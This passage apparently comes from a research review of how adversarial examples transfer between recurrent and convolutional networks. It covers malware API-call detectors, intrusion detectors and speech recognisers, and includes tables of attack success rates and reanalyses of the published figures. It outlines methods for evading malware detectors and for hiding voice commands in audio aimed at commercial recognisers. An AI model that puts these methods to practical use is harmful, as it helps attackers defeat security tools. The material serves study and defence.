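The classifiers take windows of 140 calls. Each call is one of 314 types, and the input represents it as 314 numbers, with a 1 for its type and 0s elsewhere. A classifier labels each window separately, and one malicious window is enough to flag the whole program.

The surrogate is a GRU with 64 units. Rosenberg and colleagues trained it on the target's labels in repeated rounds, as Papernot and colleagues had done with image classifiers. They started with 70 real samples, and each new round added a shifted copy of every sample:

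x′ = x + 0.2 · sign(J(x))

Here J(x) is the gradient of the GRU's score for the label that the target gave x. Doubling the set five times turned 70 samples into 2,240. As written, the formula produces inputs that no program could generate, because a call's entries become values such as 0.2 or 0.8. The experimental classifiers can label such inputs, but a commercial detector that accepts only programs couldn't.

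To attack a window, the procedure picks a random position and inserts the call that best matches the signs of the GRU's gradient. Each later call shifts one place toward the end, and the last one moves into the next window. The procedure keeps inserting calls this way until the target no longer labels the window malicious.

The table gives results for ten of the 14 targets, averaged over three runs. The last column is calculated from the one before it and explained below.

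| Target | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success | Added calls, as printed (%) | Added calls per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN | 96.42% | 100% | 0.0005 | 50 |
| GRU | 97.32% | 100% | 0.0016 | 160 |
| Plain RNN | 97.90% | 100% | 0.0023 | 230 |
| LSTM | 98.26% | 99.99% | 0.0017 | 170 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 97.90% | 93.48% | 0.0029 | 290 |
| Fully connected network | 94.70% | 95.66% | 0.0049 | 490 |
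| Random forest | 98.90% | 99.44% | 0.0009 | 90 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 91.10% | 71.45% | 0.0027 | 270 |
| SVM | 86.18% | 70.90% | 0.0007 | 70 |
| Logistic regression | 89.22% | 69.73% | 0.0007 | 70 |

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the attack did worse on models such as the SVM because their decision boundaries differ more from the GRU's. The random forest doesn't fit this explanation well, since it has no gated state but was almost as easy to fool as the LSTM. The SVM and logistic regression may just be less fragile, as simple models were in Demontis and colleagues' tests, but that doesn't explain the result for the boosted trees.

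Changing the classifier's input affected the attack's success more than switching from an LSTM to a CNN. In a smaller experiment, the attack fooled an LSTM 96.03% of the time when its input was only API calls, but 45.95% of the time when the input also included which text strings the program contained. Attacking both inputs raised the rate to 82.27%.

### What the success rates can show

This attack isn't pure transfer, because the GRU is partly a copy of each target and the attack uses the target's outputs to determine when to stop. Even a poor surrogate can succeed often if the attack makes enough attempts. If each insertion had an independent 10% chance of flipping the label, seven attempts would succeed 52% of the time and 30 attempts 96% of the time. The published procedure sets no limit on attempts, but most of the success rates are below 100%, so the researchers must have stopped unsuccessful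 attacks at some point.

*REPLICANT* (2026) tested attacks on malware detectors whose architecture differed from the surrogate's, and its results suggest how much the target's answers can help an attacker. Samples made on the surrogate evaded the target 44.7% of the time. An attack strategy learned on the surrogate evaded it 87.4% of the time with up to 20 queries to the target, and passed the success rate of the premade samples after about two queries.

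Rosenberg and colleagues tested random changes as a control. These fooled the fully connected network 50.29% of the time, compared with 95.66% for the full attack, so the GRU's guidance raised the success rate on that target by about 45 percentage points. They say random changes were also much less effective on the other classifiers, but they give no figure for the CNN. The CNN needed so few added calls that random ones might have fooled it unusually often.

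The paper's definition of success doesn't test whether adversarial examples made for one type of classifier can fool another, though the paper presents its results as evidence that they can. Each target had its own surrogate and its own adversarial sequences, so sequences made for the LSTM, for example, weren't tried on the CNN.

The results show that a GRU can learn enough about a CNN from 2,240 labels to choose damaging insertions, and that a convolutional target needn't be harder to attack this way than a recurrent one, since the CNN was easier to fool than the bidirectional LSTM. They can't show whether a GRU and a CNN trained separately share weaknesses, or whether transfer works in only one direction. Rosenberg and colleagues tried an LSTM surrogate, which worked about as well as the GRU, but no convolutional one.

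A direct test would be to train the GRU and the CNN on separately labelled programs, use one network to insert a fixed number of calls, and try each finished sequence once on the other network. A second GRU and a second CNN would provide the same-architecture baselines.

### Why the CNN needed the fewest added calls

The column of added calls is almost certainly mislabelled as a percentage. Rosenberg and colleagues define it as the number of added calls divided by the length of the sequence, which averages about 100,000 calls. If the CNN's 0.0005 were a percentage, the attack would have added half a call to a program of average length, but it must add at least one to fool a detector that has flagged the program. The figures for the random forest, SVM and logistic regression would also come to less than one call. All these values make sense as plain ratios, and the CNN's is then 0.05%, or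 about 50 calls in 100,000.

This conversion is rough because the ratio is an average over programs of very different lengths. One added call in a program of 1,000 calls counts as much as 100 added calls in a program of 100,000.

The CNN's global max pooling may explain its low figure. Each of its 128 filters covers three consecutive calls, and pooling keeps only the filter's strongest response in the window. An inserted call creates three new groups of three. If one of them strongly activates a filter associated with benign programs, that filter's pooled value rises by the full amount. Averaging over the window's 138 positions would reduce the effect of one such response to less than 1% of its size.

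But max pooling can also help the detector. If another filter responds strongly to a malicious pattern, its pooled value stays high unless the new call lands inside that pattern or pushes it out of the window. Whether pooling makes the CNN easier to fool therefore depends on which filters the CNN relies on. Fooling the random forest, which has no pooling layer, took only about 90 added calls per 100,000, so a detector without pooling can also be fooled with few added calls.

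The number of flagged windows could matter more. A program with 100,000 calls has about 714 windows, and the attack must change every window that the target flags. If the CNN flags 50 and the LSTM flags 170, and each flagged window needs one insertion, that would reproduce the difference between the two networks even if every window were equally easy to fool. Rosenberg and colleagues do not report the number of flagged windows or any test with a different pooling layer.

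### A generator trained against six LSTMs

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, also trained a recurrent surrogate on the target's labels, but they used it to train a second recurrent network that generates the insertions. After each original call, this generator adds one extra call or none. Choosing a call is a discrete step that blocks the gradient, so during training the generator passes the surrogate a smooth approximation of its choice, called Gumbel-Softmax. It learns by minimising

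L = log(p) − γ · q

where p is the surrogate's probability that the altered sequence is malicious and q is the generator's average probability of adding nothing. A larger γ discourages insertions.

After training, the generator can alter a new sequence without querying the target again. This avoids the repeated attempts in Rosenberg and colleagues' attack, but the target's labels still influenced the generator throughout training. Hu and Tan also tuned the attack's settings separately for each target. The table gives the share of test-set malware that each target detected.

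| Target | Detected before the attack | Detected after |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 90.74% | 11.95% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 90.93% | 0.95% |
| LSTM with averaging | 93.53% | 1.36% |
| Bidirectional LSTM with averaging | 92.51% | 1.67% |
| LSTM with attention | 92.45% | 0.51% |
| Bidirectional LSTM with attention | 92.99% | 3.03% |

The surrogate was a bidirectional LSTM with attention, but the target with the same design was not the easiest to fool. Hu and Tan found that the surrogate fit the plain LSTM's outputs less well, and they use this to explain why that target was the hardest to fool. When a surrogate is trained by querying the target, how well it fits the target's outputs can matter more for transfer than whether the two share a design.

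The dataset had only 180 programs, of which 36 were for testing. If 70% of those were malicious, as in the full set, there would be about 25 malicious test programs, and each would change the detection rate by about 4 percentage points. A detection rate of 0.51% can't be a share of 25 programs, and Hu and Tan don't explain what else they counted.

They proposed that future work test whether a recurrent surrogate can fit a CNN and whether a convolutional surrogate can fit an RNN. Rosenberg and colleagues' experiment covers only the first case.

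### Security classifiers in 2025 and 2026

No malware, intrusion or network-traffic study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure transfer between convolutional and recurrent networks without querying the target. Some recent attacks still train a surrogate model on the target's responses to queries. Tan, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used this method against both a CNN and an LSTM in *A Practical Adversarial Attack against Sequence-based Deep Learning Malware Classifiers*, and fooled the CNN 64.4% of the time on Android API calls. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) trained a small neural network as a surrogate on a random forest's labels.

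Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) came closest to a pure transfer test in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*. They trained source and target detectors on separate recordings of a car's internal network and didn't query the target. They had no convolutional detector but included same-architecture baselines for LSTMs and GRUs. The next table covers messages that the attacker filled with random values, then altered with a version of DeepFool. Damage is the fall in the share of malicious messages detected, in percentage points, and normalised transfer is calculated from it.

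| Source → target (two-layer networks) | Transferred attack | White-box attack | Normalised transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → second LSTM | 21.2 | 59.9 | 0.35 |
| LSTM → GRU | 19.0 | 54.6 | 0.35 |
| GRU → second GRU | 18.1 | 54.6 | 0.33 |
| GRU → LSTM | 20.1 | 59.9 | 0.34 |

Switching between an LSTM and a GRU made almost no difference. Most of the damage disappeared even between two networks of the same design.

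These perturbations were large. On average, they moved the most heavily altered value in each message by about 70% of its full range. In the same test, attacks made on the LSTM reduced a feed-forward detector's detection rate by 20.3 points, while attacks made on the feed-forward detector reduced the LSTM's by only 0.6. Perturbation size may also explain this difference, because the attack stops as soon as it fools the model it was made on, and the changes that fooled the feed-forward detector were less than a quarter as large as those that fooled the LSTM.

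*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer from a fully connected network to a CNN and to two CNNs with recurrent layers added. The inputs were summaries of network connections, not sequences. On a measure of damage the researchers call severity, PGD examples scored 54.38 on the CNN and 53.80 on the CNN with an LSTM. Many of the examples broke the rules of network traffic, such as by pairing a protocol with a service that can't use it. After the researchers removed those, both scores fell to 0.16.

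The same validity check could distort a comparison of source models. None of the examples that Grini and colleagues made on the CNN with FGSM, BIM, PGD or DeepFool was valid. A CNN could therefore look like a useless source because its examples fail the check, even if its gradients align well with the target's.

Other recent studies show that the choice of target can easily affect the result. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), when the attacker knew most, strategies learned against boosted trees evaded a CNN 96.8% of the time, while strategies learned against the CNN evaded boosted trees 65.0% of the time. The study didn't include a recurrent network or identify the cause of the difference. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) reports an average success rate of 41% for attacks made on a feed-forward network.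 But that rate counts every altered attack record that a detector labels normal, and one of the detectors, a simple linear classifier, already missed 57% of the unaltered attacks.

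## Speech recognition, where targeted transfer often fails

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) replaced the recurrent layer of a small speech recogniser with a convolutional one. The transfer rate of attacks between copies of the recogniser rose from 42% to 88%. This is unusually direct evidence that recurrence can hinder transfer, but it comes from targeted attacks on a recogniser with a vocabulary of only nine words.

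### From sound to text

A typical recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and turns each frame into spectral features, which describe how much energy the sound has at different frequencies. These are usually mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which come from fixed, hand-designed filters. A neural network then assigns a character to each frame, and a decoding step merges the repeats, so ten frames labelled "cccaaatttt" become "cat". Some newer recognisers instead use a second network, the decoder, to write the text one piece at a time.

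A targeted attack has to control the whole output. If the first three frames come out as "h", the recogniser outputs "hat" instead of the target word and the attack fails, though "hat" would count as a success for an untargeted attack. Targeted transfer also becomes less likely as the phrase gets longer. If each word of the attacker's phrase had an independent 80% chance of transferring, a five-word phrase would transfer 33% of the time and a 15-word sentence only 3.5% of the time.

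### Copies that resist each other's attacks

Abdullah and colleagues wanted to explain an earlier result with DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser built around an LSTM. Researchers had trained copies of it from different random seeds and attacked 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, using 11 target phrases such as "open the door". None of the 17,243 adversarial recordings made another copy output the target phrase, even among its ten most probable transcriptions. Nearly 240,000 recordings made with PGD also failed.

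Attacks transferred poorly even between copies of a model trained from the same seed. The researchers attributed this to graphics processors, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, giving the copies different decision boundaries.

The baseline transfer rate between models with the same architecture was therefore zero. A convolutional source couldn't have lowered it, so a difference in architecture isn't needed to explain the failure.

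Transfer was possible when the attacker chose an easier target. When the target was the source model's second most likely transcription, 6.5% of the low-distortion recordings and 40% of the high-distortion ones transferred. For the third most likely transcription, the rates were 3.0% and 31%.

### Changing one stage at a time

Abdullah and colleagues first tried removing or changing parts of DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% every time. They then built a much smaller recogniser with about 250,000 parameters and a recurrent layer without gates. They trained five copies to transcribe one-second recordings of the numbers one to nine, using identical settings, including the random seed.

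Their attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + J(x + δ, t)

where t is the attacker's chosen word. The first term favours small perturbations, but there is no fixed budget. The researchers kept only recordings that the source misheard with more than 99% confidence, and they counted a transfer only if the other copy wrote exactly the chosen word. The average over all pairs of copies was 42%.

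They then changed one factor at a time and trained five new copies for each change. The last column of the table, calculated from the transfer rates, compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) with those of the original recogniser.

| Factor | Change | Transfer rate | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original recogniser | 42% | – |
| Output type | One label per recording instead of one character per frame | 99% | Over 100 times higher |
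| Recurrent layer | Convolutional layer of similar size | 88% | 10 times higher |
| MFCC features | Trainable layers | 60% | 2 times higher |
| Input type | Images of handwritten digits | 19% | 3 times lower |
| Vocabulary size | 30 words instead of 9 | 19% | 3 times lower |
| Sequence length | Four numbers instead of one | 4% | 17 times lower |

Recurrence has the second-largest effect in percentage points, after output type. But percentage points understate changes close to 0% or 100%, and when effects are measured by the change in odds, both output type and sequence length matter more than recurrence. The ranking also depends on how much the researchers varied each factor. Real recognisers have vocabularies of hundreds of thousands of words, so vocabulary size could matter far more in practice than it did in this experiment.

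Four-number sequences transferred 4% of the time, close to the 3% expected if each number transfers independently 42% of the time. Each word may be just as vulnerable in a longer sequence, which would transfer less often only because the attacker has to succeed on more words.

Abdullah and colleagues note that targeted attacks on speaker recognition systems do transfer. These systems use a pipeline similar to that of speech recognition, but they produce a single label identifying who is talking. This supports the idea that output type matters for transfer.

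The input-type result is harder to interpret because the researchers flattened each image into one long row of pixels and ran it through the speech pipeline, including the MFCC step. When they trained ordinary convolutional image classifiers of about the same size on MNIST, targeted attacks transferred 100% of the time. The 19% rate is therefore probably due more to the speech processing than to the use of images.

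Abdullah and colleagues think MFCCs protect the recogniser by smoothing its decision boundaries. Demontis and colleagues' results suggest that smoothing has two opposing effects, since smooth models were harder to fool but also made better sources. In Abdullah and colleagues' experiment, the source and target always had the same features, so it shows only the net result.

### What the recurrent layer changes

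Abdullah and colleagues don't explain in detail how recurrence reduces transfer. They suspected the recurrent layer because speech recognisers had one and image classifiers didn't, and because other attacks on recurrent models had failed to transfer. They expect LSTMs and GRUs to reduce transfer further, since these have more weights, but they tested only the plain recurrent layer.

The carried state could be responsible. If the target outputs a wrong character, its state is not what the attacker intended, and that state also influences the next characters. A lingering disturbance helped the attacker in the video experiments, where any wrong label was enough, but it may prevent an attacker from producing one particular word. Vanishing gradients are a less likely cause, because this network produces an output at every frame.

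Scoring whole words also magnifies the difference. The English names of the numbers one to nine average four letters. If letters transferred independently, a success rate of 97% per letter would give 88% per word, and 80% per letter would give 42%. Recurrence could therefore halve the word-level rate even if its effect on each letter were fairly modest.

Each output of the convolutional version may also have depended on less of the recording, since a single convolutional layer covers a limited span. Testing a convolutional recogniser whose filters covered the whole second would help separate the effect of recurrence from the effect of context length.

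More importantly, the source and target always had the same architecture. The 42% (recurrent) and 88% (convolutional) rates give a baseline for transfer within each family, which most other studies lack, but they don't measure transfer between families. Suppose that recordings made on the convolutional version fooled the recurrent one 42% of the time. That is about half the convolutional baseline, but it equals the recurrent baseline, which is the right comparison for a recurrent target, so crossing between families would not have reduced the transfer rate.

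The number of independent tests may also be small. The researchers made 4,050 adversarial recordings for the original recogniser, but they saved up to ten versions of each attack as it progressed, so there could be as few as 81 separate attacks per copy. They also don't report the size of the perturbations. If the recurrent version was easier to fool directly, the perturbations made for it could have stayed smaller and therefore transferred less.

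The effect disappears in large recognisers. Abdullah and colleagues trained several copies of wav2letter, a convolutional design with no recurrent layers, on 1,000 hours of speech, and none of the targeted attacks transferred between the copies. Targeted attacks therefore failed to transfer among both convolutional and recurrent models at realistic scale, and removing recurrence made no visible difference.

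### Is the attack to blame?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* that the DeepSpeech attacks failed to transfer because they were too closely fitted to one model, not because recognisers resist transfer by nature. They think transfer depends more on how well the adversarial features survive disturbance than on how similar the two models are.

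They hid ten spoken commands in two-second clips of songs. They used the same basic attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 but made the result robust to added noise. Five of the commands transferred. The table shows the share, calculated from the reported counts, of successful recordings that also worked on a later version of DeepSpeech and on Microsoft's commercial service.

| Command | Recordings that fooled the source | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft |
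|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 99% | 85% |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 17% | 96% |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 17% | 22% |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0% | 43% |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0% | 95% |

The last row is the best evidence for their view, because the command never transferred to the next version of the same recogniser but nearly always transferred to another company's service. In a second test, Chen and colleagues used Kaldi, an older type of recogniser, to make recordings for two commands, and both commands fooled services from Google and Microsoft.

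The percentages are less reliable than they look. All the recordings for each command are successive versions of a single attack on one song clip, so the sample is effectively ten commands, half of which transferred. For the other five, the researchers found only fragments, such as "to my home" instead of "navigate to my home". They also counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most likely transcriptions or Microsoft's top five.

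The perturbations were also loud. The recordings had signal-to-noise ratios between about 4 and 12 decibels (dB), where 10 dB means that the noise has a tenth of the signal's power. Perturbations this loud may contain something close to real speech, which any good recogniser would pick up. A listening test would show whether people could also hear the commands.

Chen and colleagues plausibly suggest that a command's letter timing affects whether it transfers to other recognisers. DeepSpeech sometimes recognised "weather" when its letters spanned only about 120 milliseconds, faster than anyone could say the word. Another recogniser may align letters with audio frames differently and miss it. Letter timing was closer to that of synthetic speech in the one- and two-second clips than in the four-second clips, and the two-second clips gave the best results.

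The dispute leaves the role of recurrence unresolved. Chen and colleagues show that targeted transfer from a recurrent recogniser is possible, but the design of the commercial targets is unknown.

### Easy to disrupt, hard to steer

Untargeted attacks transfer between architectures more easily than targeted ones. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) compared LSTM recognisers with Transformers and with Wav2Vec2, a Transformer-based model that first learns from unlabelled speech. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words and can therefore exceed 100%.

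In the table, an untargeted attack succeeded if the error rate against the correct text is high, and a targeted attack succeeded if the error rate against the attacker's sentence is low.

| Source → target | Error without an attack | Untargeted attack: error against the correct text | Targeted attack: error against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM → LSTM with a decoder | 5.0% | 121% | 85.8% |
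| LSTM → Transformer | 4.1% | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer → LSTM with a decoder | 5.0% | 14.1% | 95.8% |
| Wav2Vec2 → Wav2Vec2, less fine-tuning | 6.3% | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Wav2Vec2 → Wav2Vec2 Large | 2.9% | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large → Wav2Vec2 | 3.5% | 37.5% | 62.7% |

The two LSTM recognisers share an encoder, so the 121% figure isn't evidence that separately trained recurrent networks share weaknesses. Even with those shared weights, few of the attacker's words transferred in the targeted attack.

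Untargeted attacks transferred better from the LSTM to the Transformer than in the other direction. Attacks made on the LSTM added 30 percentage points to the Transformer's error, while attacks made on the Transformer added only 9 to the LSTM's. The Transformer doesn't seem to be easier to fool in general, because when Olivier and Raj used Wav2Vec2 as the source for both at 20 dB, the LSTM's error rose by 18 points and the Transformer's by 4. Direct PGD attacks also did more damage to the LSTMs. The recurrent network therefore looks like the better source here, although the two directions don't exactly mirror each other, because the sources had no decoder and the targets did. Olivier and Raj also tested only one trained model of each kind and didn't test random noise.

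With a targeted attack, the LSTM became the harder model to fool. Even with full access, the attack succeeded on only 66% of recordings for the LSTM with a decoder, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 14 dB. It succeeded on every recording for the comparable Transformer, at 37 dB, so the perturbation had about 200 times less power relative to the speech. Olivier and Raj find the contrast hard to explain. The state an LSTM carries forward may explain it, since one disturbance can spoil many later words without producing the words the attacker wants. The low success rate with full access also means that targeted transfer to LSTMs fails partly because these models are hard to steer with any attack.

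### Pretraining on unlabelled speech

Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, found that self-supervised pretraining makes targeted transfer possible at low noise levels. In this kind of pretraining, a model learns from unlabelled recordings, for example by predicting hidden parts of them. Developers then fine-tune the model on transcribed speech.

They made 85 adversarial recordings on two self-supervised models, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, at about 30 dB. They used a third model, Data2Vec, to choose the version of each recording most likely to transfer, then tested the recordings on 12 other recognisers. The table shows some of the results. The targeted column gives the share of the attacker's words that the recogniser transcribed, and the untargeted column gives the error rate against the correct text, capped at 100%.

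| Target | Pretraining data | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Same as the main sources | 80.9% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Base | Similar to the sources | 55.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Partly different | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec2 Large | Different | 19.7% | 100% |
| CRDNN, which has recurrent layers | None | 5.9% | 86.4% |
| Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

The last two rows suggest that recurrence matters little when neither target has self-supervised pretraining. Under attack, both recognisers missed most of the correct words but output hardly any of the attacker's. More noise didn't increase targeted success against them. At 22 dB, it fell to 1.5% against the CRDNN, while it rose from 66% to 86.4% against the large version of Data2Vec.

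Pretrained models are usually more accurate, which could have affected the comparison, so Olivier and colleagues included two Wav2Vec2 models with similar error rates. One was pretrained with little fine-tuning (11.1%), and the other had no pretraining (11.3%). Attacks from another pretrained model scored 43% on the first and 11% on the second, using a character-level measure on which the researchers treat anything above 20% as partial success. Accuracy alone therefore can't explain the pretrained model's vulnerability.

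Olivier and colleagues think that an attacker must exploit many features at once to hit a precise target, and that the attack transfers only if the other model shares all of them. English has about 10²⁶ possible five-word sequences, compared with ten classes in CIFAR-10. Ordinary training lets recognisers rely on different subsets of the useful features, but self-supervision pushes each model to learn as many as it can, so the subsets overlap more. The researchers didn't measure this overlap.

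They tested the first part of the argument on CIFAR-10 by trying to control a classifier's first few predictions in order, rather than only the top one. As they targeted more predictions, transfer fell from over 30% to near the 10% expected by chance, while success on the source model stayed above 95%. They also gave speech attacks the easier goal of adding "But" to the start of an otherwise unchanged sentence. This transferred 18% of the time on average between five separately trained recognisers with no self-supervised pretraining, so targeted transfer between such models is possible when the target is simple enough. These recognisers were Conformers, which combine convolution with attention and have no recurrent layers.

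### Fine-tuned copies of public models

*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where a company fine-tunes a public speech recogniser and keeps the result private. The attacker has the public model but never queries the private one. The experiments cover four models, including two versions of Whisper, in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. All four models are based on Transformers, so the experiments provide no new evidence about recurrent networks.

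The attacks were untargeted and kept the noise at least 27 dB below the speech. They raised the fine-tuned models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Nafez and colleagues report that the vulnerability persists after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech. Each target started as an exact copy of its source, so these results aren't evidence that independently trained models share weaknesses.

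Their defence, TransferBreaker, follows from the first-order formula for transfer, in which only the slope of the private model's loss along the attacker's perturbation matters. Standard adversarial training tries to reduce the slope in every direction, which is difficult for a recogniser with long outputs. TransferBreaker concentrates on attacks on the public model. It also penalises the private model if its internal features for an attacked recording are far from the public model's features for the clean recording.

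| Fine-tuning method | Error without an attack | Error on transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

An attacker who knows about the defence can apply it to their own copy of the public model and use that copy as the source. To prepare for this, TransferBreaker also trains on attacks that combine the gradients of the public and private models. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, these better-informed attacks still produced error rates of 37% to 49%, compared with 17% to 33% for attacks made on the public model.
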